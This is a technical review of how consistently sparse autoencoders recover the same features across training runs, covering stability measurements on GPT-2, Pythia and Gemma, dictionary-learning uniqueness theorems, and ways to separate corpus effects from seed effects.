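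$$\hat r_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(d_i,d_j^{(s)}\big)\ge0.7\Big\},$$

where $d_j^{(s)}$ is feature *j* of run *s*. The average was about 0.75. They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95%, which takes 91 matches out of 95, and unstable if its rate is at most 5%, or 4 matches.

The next table compares types of SAE on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work at several values of *k*.

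| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
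| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs have by far the most stable features but reconstruct less well than TopK SAEs with about as many active features. Allowing more active features in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable. JumpReLU SAEs partly avoid this trade-off. With 93 active features, a JumpReLU SAE explains as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, and only a third as many of its features are unstable.

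Other models and layers gave very different results. With 16,384 features, the unstable share was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% at layer 10, and only 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% when the dictionary grew to 65,536 features. But on GPT-2, wider dictionaries had fewer unstable features at layers 4 and 7. Stability measured at one layer and dictionary width therefore does not reliably predict stability at another.

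Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. For the SAE trained on a billion tokens, the table above gives 9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable features, but another table in the same paper gives 8.0% and 44.7% for what appears to be the same setting. Increasing training from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens changed the results by no more than this unexplained discrepancy.

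To test how much unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the reconstruction. They compared *N* stable features with 4*N* unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected the patched loss. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The comparison seems fair, since four unstable features are together active more often than one stable feature.

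But these are averages over all tokens, so they hardly change when a rare feature is missing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an auditor can ignore unstable features.

Descriptions written by a language model also differed between the two groups. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of descriptions of stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one on the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone. A description that refers to fragments of spelling is therefore an easily checked sign that a feature may be unstable, at least for this SAE.

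### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is larger than the gap between 42% and 52%, because those figures measure different things. The 42% is the share of features that two runs have in common, while the 52% is the share that recur in at least 95% of runs. The GPT-2 figure comparable to the 42% is the average reappearance rate, 75%. Likewise, the 35% of features without a match in eight other runs is comparable to the roughly 10% that recur in at most 5% of runs.

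The choice of model and the width don't explain why Paulo and Belrose found less overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on three layers of a version of Pythia-160M, and at least 52.7% of the features were stable on each layer. Stable features recur in at least 95% of runs, so two runs must share at least 50% of their features on average. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either, because Paulo and Belrose trained for eight times as many tokens, which should have increased the overlap.

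The most obvious remaining difference is that Paulo and Belrose require the encoders to match as well as the decoders, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoders. Both groups found that the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching matters little. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on the residual stream, the running sum to which each part of the network adds its output, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of a single MLP. Applying both groups' matching rules to the same pair of dictionaries would show how much of the gap comes from requiring the encoders to match.

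### The argument that high consistency is attainable

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that low overlap results from choices in design and training and that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their measure is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with features of length 1, it is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing π:

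$$\text{PW-MCC}(D,D')=\frac1p\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\big|\langle d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle\big| .$$

They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens each.

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.474 | 0.572 |

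Gated SAEs use separate parts of the encoder to determine whether a feature is active and how strongly. Two other designs scored between 0.57 and 0.63.

An average cosine of 0.82 can't be compared directly with a share of 42%, because it could mean that every feature has a partner with a cosine of 0.82, or that 80% have nearly exact partners and the rest have none. In Song and colleagues' counts for the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. A language model rated how similar the two features' descriptions were, giving an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. These ratings cover only 20 pairs in each range, but they suggest that a threshold near 0.6 or 0.7 is reasonable.

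Song and colleagues also tried six sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The scores are therefore the best that each type reached, and a researcher who chose the sparsity for other reasons could get lower ones. The best TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had *k* = 20, the smallest value they tried. This is consistent with the finding, both by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, that smaller *k* increases overlap. Song and colleagues report no strong trade-off between consistency and reconstruction, but the GPT-2 table above shows one within TopK.

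The ranking of the SAE types is harder to reconcile, because ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores here but the highest stability on GPT-2. Dead features may explain part of this, since Song and colleagues found many of them in their ReLU SAEs and PW-MCC includes them in the average. If 45% of features were dead with a cosine of 0.15 and the others averaged 0.75, the score would be 0.48, even though the active features recurred fairly well. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives inactive features.

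Rare features were less consistent. In the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for features active on at most 2.4 tokens per million to 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700. An auditor interested in rare behaviour therefore can't rely on a high average across all features and should look at the consistency of similarly rare ones.

One of Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data, with 16 true features in only 8 dimensions, should be compared with a chance baseline. The TopK SAE reached an average absolute cosine of 0.97 with the true features, and the ReLU SAE reached 0.63. Even random directions are often close together in so few dimensions. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE may have found almost nothing.

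### Reconstruction can settle before the features do

Reconstruction loss can flatten before training has run long enough for features to recur. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, compares every similarity score with a null baseline for random dictionaries and treats pairs of runs as dependent. With little compute and a fixed store of activations, reconstruction could seem to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the null baseline. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in what the features did lagged behind. The same abstract appears under the title *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two entries are not independent confirmations.

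Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also at ICML 2026, studied SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with *n* = 128. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the average nearest-neighbour cosine between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73. This is 2.44 times the null, so the null must be about 0.30. A perfect score would be only 3.3 times the null, and this limit changes with dimension because the null does, so such ratios are not comparable between models of different dimension. Subtracting the null and dividing by the largest possible gain over it gives (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.61, which is easier to compare.

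Liu also found that replacing dead features with new ones during training can temporarily raise the similarity between runs. The score jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without replacement. Different runs may have received similar replacements, for instance because the procedure took them from the same badly reconstructed inputs. Measuring similarity only at epoch 10 would have made the features seem highly reproducible, so it is safer to measure it at several points in training.

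Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap with less training data. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million activations reconstructed nearly as well as a reference SAE trained on 500 million, but the share of BatchTopK features that matched the reference was still rising, from 17% to 29%.

### Features from untrained networks

A clear description of a feature doesn't show that the network learned the concept described, though researchers often take it as evidence that the feature is real. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that even SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers produce features with plausible automatic descriptions. Such a network has learned nothing, so its features can't represent concepts learned in training. The descriptions may still be accurate, because different words produce different activations even in a random network,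 and a feature that responds to certain words is easy to describe.

Randomising part of the SAE instead of the network gives a similar result. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, which fix either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines also scored close to the trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

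Repeated training distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy of it. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the trained network had a large group of stable features, while the random network had a much smaller stable share and most of its features were unstable. Many of the random network's features still received high scores for their descriptions, so those scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

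As a control, a researcher can train a few SAEs with different seeds on an untrained copy of the network and apply the same matching rule. If features recur about as often as in the trained network, their recurrence may come from the text or the architecture, so it is not evidence that the network learned them.

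## Why equally accurate dictionaries contain different features

Repeated training shows which features don't recur, but not why. The reason matters to an auditor who finds a deception feature in one run and no match for it in a second. If training stopped at a poor solution, a better run might find the feature again, but if many dictionaries describe the activations equally well, more training of the same kind won't help. Some data meet conditions that allow only one possible dictionary, and most causes of disagreement between runs are violations of one of those conditions.

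### Data that only one dictionary fits

Suppose every activation is exactly $x_i=Dz_i$, where *D* has *p* features and each code $z_i$ has at most *k* nonzero strengths. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, ask when any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most *k* active features must be *D* itself, up to the order and scale of its features. They require *D* to satisfy the spark condition:

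$$Dz=Dz'\ \text{ with } z,z' \text{ both } k\text{-sparse}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad z=z' .$$

Any 2*k* features must be linearly independent. Otherwise, some activation has two different codes even when the dictionary is known.

To prove this for *k* = 1, let the data contain one nonzero multiple of each feature of *D*. If another dictionary *B* reproduces each of these activations with a single feature, that feature must be parallel to the activation. No two features of *D* are parallel, so each is matched by a different feature of *B*. These matches account for all *p* features of *B*.

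For larger *k*, consider the activations in which the same *k* features of *D* are active. Dictionary *B* has $\binom pk$ sets of *k* features, so among $k\binom pk$ such activations, at least *k* must use the same set in *B*. If those activations are linearly independent, they span the same *k*-dimensional space as the original features, so the set in *B* spans it too. Repeating this for every active set shows that *D* and *B* have the same *k*-dimensional spans, and the intersections of these spans give the features. For *k* = 2, the planes of $d_1,d_2$ and of $d_1,d_3$ share only the line through $d_1$.

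This argument requires $k\binom pk^2$ activations. Hillar and Sommer show that if the strengths are random and *D* is fixed in advance, *k* + 1 activations from each active set are enough, with probability one.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the data need not contain every active set. A collection of active sets suffices if each feature belongs to the same number of sets and the sets containing a given feature have only that feature in common. If the features are arranged in a circle, the *p* runs of *k* neighbours form such a collection, and the total required is $p(k-1)\binom pk+p$ activations. For *p* = 6 and *k* = 2, this is 96, compared with 450 for Hillar and Sommer's first theorem and 45 for random strengths.

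Absorption can arise without any error when the requirement on the sets fails. In the spelling example from the first section, every set that contains the feature for *short* also contains the feature for "begins with S", so the requirement fails and two exact dictionaries exist.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise. If *B* reproduces every activation to within ε, each feature of *D* has a rescaled partner in *B* at a distance of at most

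$$\|d_j-c_j\,b_{\pi(j)}\|_2\le C_1\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $C_1$ depends on *D* and the codes. Recovery thus degrades in proportion to the noise, but only while $C_1\varepsilon$ stays below a limit. For features of length 1, that limit is half the distance between the two closest features, counting a feature and its negative as the same. Some such limit is unavoidable. If the permitted error exceeds half the distance between two features, one feature midway between them can replace both when they occur alone, and the other is free to be anything.

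The guarantee also covers dictionaries that minimise the total number of active features for a given error, but it then requires a somewhat larger sample. This objective is closer to that of a BatchTopK SAE, which limits only the average number of active features per input.

### Which of these conditions can be checked

Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition when *n* is at least 2*k*. For GPT-2 with *k* = 64, *n* is 768, well above the required 128. Checking the condition for a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all dictionaries. The Babel function provides a sufficient test: if $\mu_{2k-1}(D)<1$, any 2*k* features are linearly independent. But by the earlier estimate, a random dictionary with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions passes this test only up to about *k* = 4.

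Finding a violation is easier. The condition fails if the dictionary contains a feature and its negative or, for *k* of 2 or more, two features and a third that lies in the plane they span. It also fails for the two exact dictionaries in four dimensions from the first section, because five vectors in four dimensions are always linearly dependent.

Garfinkle and Hillar suggest testing whether the learned dictionary and codes meet the theorem's assumptions. If they do, the solution is unique up to the noise. However, no SAE of realistic size could pass this test. With *p* = 16,384 and *k* = 64, the formula requires about 10¹⁸⁶ activations. That many are sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test doesn't show that the dictionary is ambiguous. A researcher can still do a partial check by searching the learned codes for features that are never active without a particular other feature.

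The noise is a more serious obstacle. If activations have length 1 and a mean near zero, a TopK SAE that explains 89% of the variance leaves an error of about 0.33. If 64 roughly perpendicular features contribute equally to an activation, each has a strength of about 1/8. Replacing one with a perpendicular direction changes the reconstruction by about 0.18, which is well below the SAE's existing error, so this level of accuracy doesn't determine every feature.

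### What agreement proves in k-means

The uniqueness theorems assume that a true dictionary generated the data. K-means clustering shows what happens without that assumption. It is dictionary learning in which each data point has one active feature of strength 1, so the features are the cluster centres and the error is the distance to the nearest centre.

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) show that a clustering method that finds the exact minimum of its objective gives consistent results across large samples if the distribution has a unique minimiser, but not if symmetry gives it several. In *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, Rakhlin and Caponnetto (2006) show that a unique solution remains stable even if the whole sample is replaced, but that when there are several minimisers, replacing on the order of √*m* of the *m* examples is enough to move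 the solution from one to another.

For example, suppose two centres are fitted to three tight clusters of equal frequency at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. Merging the clusters at 0 and 4 gives a mean squared error of 2.67, while merging those at 4 and 10 gives 6. The centres are therefore at 2 and 10 in every large sample, although no data lie near 2. If the middle cluster is at 5 instead, both mergers give an error of 4.17, and the better one in a given sample joins the middle cluster to whichever outer cluster is smaller. The outer clusters' sizes differ by about √*m* by chance, and either is equally likely to be the smaller, so two samples disagree half the time.

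Two centres misdescribe three clusters in both cases, but the runs disagree only in the second. Agreement between runs shows that the objective has one clear best solution, but that solution may still be an artefact of the objective. In the spelling example, the L1 penalty is strictly lower for the absorbing dictionary, so if every run found the best solution, they would all learn the same faulty "begins with S" feature.

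### Local optima

These results concern exact minima, but gradient training can stop elsewhere. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an example with two true features that never occur together and an SAE with two features and *k* = 1. The first SAE feature has the larger pre-activation on both true features, so the second is never selected and receives no gradient.

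Suppose the true features are equally common and 60 degrees apart. On its own, the first SAE feature minimises the error by pointing midway between them, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on each. Using both SAE features would reduce the error to zero, but no small change in the weights makes the second one activate. The initial weights determine whether a run gets stuck here and which of the two SAE features dies.

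Tang and colleagues call this merging feature absorption, although it differs from the failure in the spelling example, where a general feature fails to activate on a special case. They also state a theorem that every achievable pattern of merging has a local minimum, but their preprint doesn't prove it, and the theorem seems to need a further condition. If the true features are perpendicular and one is more common, training the encoder along with the decoder turns the shared feature towards the more common one until the two are no longer merged.

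Dead features and bad starts probably explain some of the disagreement between real SAEs, but two results suggest that they don't explain all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead features, about a tenth of the features were still unstable. They also started an SAE from features that had recurred in at least about 30% of earlier runs, and after brief further training, some of these had moved to directions that recurred less often. If local optima were the only problem, these features should have stayed where they were.

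### Regions with many possible axes

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable features occupy a region of activation space that every run finds, and that each run chooses different axes for it. They measured the size of the region by its effective rank, computed from the singular values $s_i$ of the matrix whose columns are the features:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big),\qquad q_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

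This measure equals *r* when *r* singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable features, depending on the cutoff, and about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The unstable features are thus more concentrated, but 450 is still more than half of the available dimensions.

To test whether runs share the region, they took the leading *r* singular directions of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable features these directions contain. The amount was close to what each run's own directions contain. At high ranks this is weak evidence, because even a random 500-dimensional subspace contains 65% of the squared length of an average direction. Close agreement at *r* = 50 is stronger evidence, because a random subspace of that size would contain only 6.5%. But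 some overlap would occur without any special region, because two dictionaries trained on the same activations will both follow the directions in which those activations vary most.

Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a logistic regression to predict from a feature's direction alone whether the feature is unstable, then applying it to a different run. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cutoff, and was almost the same within a run as across runs. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in recognisable regions, even though their individual directions don't recur.

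An experiment on artificial data showed that the mechanism can work. Each activation has *n* = 32 dimensions and is a sum of eight features drawn from 100. Eighty of these features are generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one shared plane. Any three features in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for every *k* ≥ 2 and the uniqueness theorems don't apply. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspace they spanned overlapped across runs more than expected by chance.

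That 25% is lower than expected if the runs differed only in their choice of axes within the plane. A quarter of all directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given feature, so if each run placed 20 random directions there, more than 99% of them would have a match in another run. Unless this experiment used a stricter threshold than the paper's usual 0.7, the learned features probably lie partly outside the plane, or each run places very few in it.

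The artificial data also differ from a truly symmetrical distribution because they do contain 20 particular directions in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues could partly recover these from the reconstruction errors. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable feature $\hat g$ was active and computed

$$x-\hat x+\hat g .$$

If the SAE has the other features right, this equals the true feature that $\hat g$ replaced. Grouping these vectors with k-means and using the cluster centres as features brought the dictionary much closer to the true directions. This requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new features didn't improve explained variance. In this case, the data contained information about the true features that SAE training had failed to use.

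### Concepts with more than one dimension

A region with no preferred axes would arise naturally if some concepts need several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent days, years and colours as circles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an SAE to capture such a curved set, or manifold. It can do so globally, with a small group of features whose span contains the whole manifold, or locally, with many features that are each active on one stretch. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, trained SAEs in that study fell between the two, with each manifold spread over many partly redundant features.

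Dalili and Mahdavi bound how many features the local approach needs. Let a concept fill all directions of a *q*-dimensional subspace at length *t*, and let the SAE use at most *k* features for it. If *k* is less than *q*, reconstructing every point to within a sufficiently small ε takes at least

$$N\ge C\left(\frac t\varepsilon\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

features, where *C* doesn't depend on ε. If *k* is at least *q*, a basis of *q* features is enough (or a few more if strengths can't be negative).

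A circle has *q* = 2. If only one feature is active at a time, an SAE needs 32 evenly spaced features to reconstruct the circle with an error of at most 10% of the radius, because each feature stays within that error for less than 6 degrees on either side. If two can be active at a time, three features 120 degrees apart reconstruct the circle exactly. In both cases, rotating all the features by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary.

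The two solutions look very different when runs are compared. If one run's three features are rotated by 60 degrees relative to another's, every cosine between the runs is at most 0.5, so no feature recurs at a threshold of 0.7. With 32 features, every feature has a counterpart within 6 degrees however the runs are rotated, so all of them recur. Yet the boundary between "Monday" and "Tuesday" may still fall in a different place in each run. Reappearance rates can therefore hide the ambiguity when an SAE splits a low-dimensional concept into many features.

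The solution an SAE reaches depends on its penalty. Representing an activation of length *t* midway between two perpendicular features takes strengths that sum to 1.41*t*, whereas a single feature in the activation's direction needs a strength of only *t*. Adding features between the axes can therefore lower the L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the true basis doesn't minimise the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty and a spare feature, provided that the penalty is small and the concept fills its subspace evenly, because turning the spare feature towards the diagonal lowers the loss. They argue that repeating this step produces on the order of $(t/\lambda)^{q-1}$ features, though the formal theorem covers only the first step.

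In simulations with a circle, a sphere and a helix placed in 64 dimensions, five types of SAE, each trained with 256 features, spread every shape over tens to hundreds of features. The L1 argument doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, all the concepts present share the limit of *k* features, so one concept may receive fewer than *q*.

On GPT-2, L1 SAEs had the highest share of stable features, though one might expect them to vary most between runs if they divide concepts so finely. Fine division could explain their stability, since closely spaced features match at the 0.7 threshold wherever a run places them. L1 SAEs also remained the most stable type when Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold. That could be due to fine division too, or to L1 SAEs finding the same directions in every run.

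### Features that split as the dictionary grows

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see how features change with dictionary size. Some features improved the reconstruction, so they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others could replace similar features already in the smaller SAE. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many features break down into combinations of more general ones. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposed into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They conclude that SAEs give neither a complete list of features nor indivisible ones.

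Splitting can also make runs of the same size disagree. Suppose 1,000 possible splits would each improve the loss by about the same amount, and the dictionary has room for 100 of them. Two runs that choose at random will share only about ten. The disagreement would then mostly affect narrow, rare features, which is consistent with the finding that word fragments dominate the unstable features on GPT-2. A wider dictionary would have room for more of these splits, but it would also make finer splits possible, many of them again about equally useful. This may be why increasing the width raised the share of unstable features in some networks and lowered it in others.

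The theory of exact recovery is very sensitive to dictionary size. If *B* has $\bar p$ features instead of *p*, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee that at least

$$p-(r-1)(\bar p-p)$$

of the true features appear in it, where *r* is the number of active sets that contain each feature. In the circular arrangement, *r* equals *k*. With *p* = 16,384 and *k* = 64, each surplus feature removes 63 from the guarantee, and the guarantee is gone once the dictionary has 261 features too many, or 1.6%. A dictionary with too few features, on the other hand, can't meet the error limit at all. Since nobody knows the true number for a language model, if it exists, a researcher can't choose the width to satisfy the theorem.

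### When an SAE recovers the true features

The uniqueness theorems apply to any method that reproduces the data within the limits on error and sparsity. More recent theory deals specifically with SAEs, which have simple encoders. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study SAEs whose encoder rows equal the decoder columns, without offsets or an L1 penalty. They assume that each true feature is inactive with probability *S*, independently of the others, and that the directions of any two features have an inner product of zero or less. They prove that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss as *S* approaches 1, and state that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many features as the true dictionary.

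Away from that limit, even the true dictionary can give the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each pre-activation is the feature's own strength minus half of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so only the first feature remains active. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activation exactly, and a better encoder could have found them. No encoder could recover the original strengths, because the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. The error therefore comes partly from the encoder and partly from information missing from the activation.

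*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct code. It attributes the error partly to overlap between features and partly to instability in passing codes through the decoder and encoder.

The uniqueness claim of Cui and colleagues seems to need a limit on the number of active features, because the two exact dictionaries from the first section contradict it for a plain ReLU encoder. The positive and negative axes meet the assumptions, since their inner products with one another are only 0 and −1, but the Hadamard dictionary also has eight features and reconstructs everything perfectly. With only one active feature (*k* = 1), the contradiction disappears because Hillar and Sommer's argument applies.

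Tang and colleagues extend the analysis to encoders and decoders with separate weights and show that, as *S* approaches 1, inputs with a single active true feature dominate the loss. The loss is then nearly minimal exactly when the SAE perfectly reconstructs each true feature when it is active alone. The Hadamard dictionary also meets this condition, so a nearly minimal loss doesn't imply that the SAE has found the true features unless the encoder is also forced to be sparse.

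They also suggest that real networks are close enough to this limit because *S* is nearly 1. But closeness to the limit depends on how many features are active together, which *S* alone does not determine. If the true features were as numerous and as active as those of an SAE with *p* = 16,384 and *k* = 64, *S* would be 0.996 and an average of 64 features would be active at once. If the features were also independent, only about one input in 10²⁶ would have exactly one active feature. For 95% of non-empty inputs to have a single active feature, the average would have to be about 0.1, which is 640 times lower.

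Shi and colleagues illustrate why sparsity helps using two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, they almost never occur together, and a ReLU decoder can recover both with almost no unexplained variance. Language-model activations with dozens of features present at once are far from this case, so the theory doesn't yet explain why so many SAE features recur.

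### An arbitrary decomposition or a real subspace

One of two interpretations of these results is that an SAE's features are a useful but arbitrary way of dividing up the activations, as a map might divide a continuous landscape into districts. If so, runs agree where the objective has a clear optimum and disagree where it doesn't, and neither agreement nor disagreement shows which units the network itself uses. K-means shows that this is possible, and the changes with dictionary size fit this interpretation well.

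On the other view, the network has real units, but some of them are subspaces, and the runs differ only in the axes they find within each subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for one case. They replace single features with blocks of *r* directions and penalise the effective dimension of each block. Suppose one concept fills a *q*-dimensional subspace evenly, *r* is at least *q*, the penalty is suitable and one block is active. Then every best solution uses a single block that spans exactly that subspace, and the solutions differ only in which block they use and in a rotation within it.

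Gerasimov and colleagues interpret their results in the second way, but acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature. Their region of 450 to 500 dimensions is too large to be one concept. It could contain many small subspaces, each with its own meaning, or it could just be where SAEs fit rare details in arbitrary ways, and its reproducibility is consistent with both explanations.

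A more decisive experiment would divide the unstable region into small blocks in each run, for example by grouping features that are active in related contexts, and then match the blocks between runs. If the second view is right, matched blocks should overlap much more than random groups of the same features or blocks from an untrained network do. Replacing an activation's component in a block with the component from another input should also change the model's output in the same way, whichever run supplied the block. If the decomposition is arbitrary, the blocks should recur little better than single features, and the effects of the replacement should depend on the run.

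The shape of the activations within a recurring block would then show whether single directions in it are meaningful. If the activations spread evenly in all directions, an auditor should attach a label such as "deception" to the whole block rather than to one of its axes. If they concentrate along a few lines, as in the artificial data with 20 features in a plane, the network has meaningful directions there that the SAE failed to find.

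## Comparing dictionaries trained on different corpora

An SAE can learn a feature only if the network uses that feature on the SAE's training text, so two dictionaries trained on different corpora should differ. Two dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds also differ, so a researcher has to measure both kinds of disagreement to find out how much the corpus matters.

### Separating the corpus from the seed

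The researcher trains several SAEs on each of two corpora, using a new seed for every run and keeping the network, layer, width, sparsity and number of tokens fixed. Let $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ be the average shares of matched features between runs on the same corpus, and $s_{12}$ the average share between runs on different corpora. The effect of the corpus is

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}+s_{22}}{2}-s_{12}.$$

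The numbers in this table are invented to show why $s_{12}$ alone is misleading.

| Invented shares of matched features | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on web text | 44% | 78% |
| Two runs on chat data | 40% | 74% |
| One run on web text, one on chat data | 41% | 41% |
| Effect of the corpus | 1 point | 35 points |

A researcher who trains one SAE per corpus sees only the third row, which doesn't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the seed. In each network, 59% of the features have no match. In network 1, a new seed alone leaves 58% without a match, so changing the corpus adds only 1 point. In network 2, a new seed alone leaves only 24% without a match, and the corpus accounts for the other 35 points.

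Each run on the same corpus should use a separate sample of it. Otherwise Δ also includes the effect of drawing new text from the same source. A web run and a chat run should start from different initial weights, because sharing them can raise $s_{12}$ and hide a real effect.

Pairs that share a run are not independent, but a permutation test accounts for this. If the corpus made no difference, every way of dividing the runs into two equal groups would be equally likely to give the largest Δ. With two seeds per corpus, there are only three divisions, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance a third of the time. There are 10 divisions with three seeds and 35 with four, so a significance level of 5% requires at least four seeds per corpus.

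The same runs also help separate the effects of corpus and seed on individual features. An auditor's deception feature depends on the corpus if it recurs in every chat run and no web run, and on the seed if it recurs in half the runs on each corpus. The network may represent a concept but rarely use it on web text, so a feature that appears only with chat data isn't necessarily an artefact of that data.

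Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a full sample and one trained on a random fraction of it converge to the same features as the sample grows. The proof assumes that both sample losses approach the same expected loss, that training finds the minimum, and that the minimum is unique up to the order of the features. Two different corpora generally have different expected losses, so dictionaries trained on them may not converge, even with more data.

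Filtering a corpus can have a similar effect, so two groups that filter the same web text differently have in effect trained on different corpora. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. When each method kept 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, those chosen by the second method were 29% longer on average. SAEs trained on the second method's selections reconstructed activations less well, but their features had better automatic descriptions in 79% of matched comparisons across all the models tested.

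### Which setting changes the features most

In an informal study published as a forum post, the author concluded that the corpus affected the learned features more than any other training setting tested. The author trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 Small, most of them at layer 8, and compared decoder directions by nearest neighbour with a cosine threshold of 0.7. Runs with different seeds shared 55% to 85% of their features. Runs with different types of SAE shared 40% to 60%, and runs with different sparsity shared 40% to 55%. Most features of a small dictionary also appeared in a larger one.

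The two runs on different corpora used the same seed, so they probably started from the same weights. This should have increased their agreement, but they still agreed less than runs with different seeds did, which makes the result more convincing.

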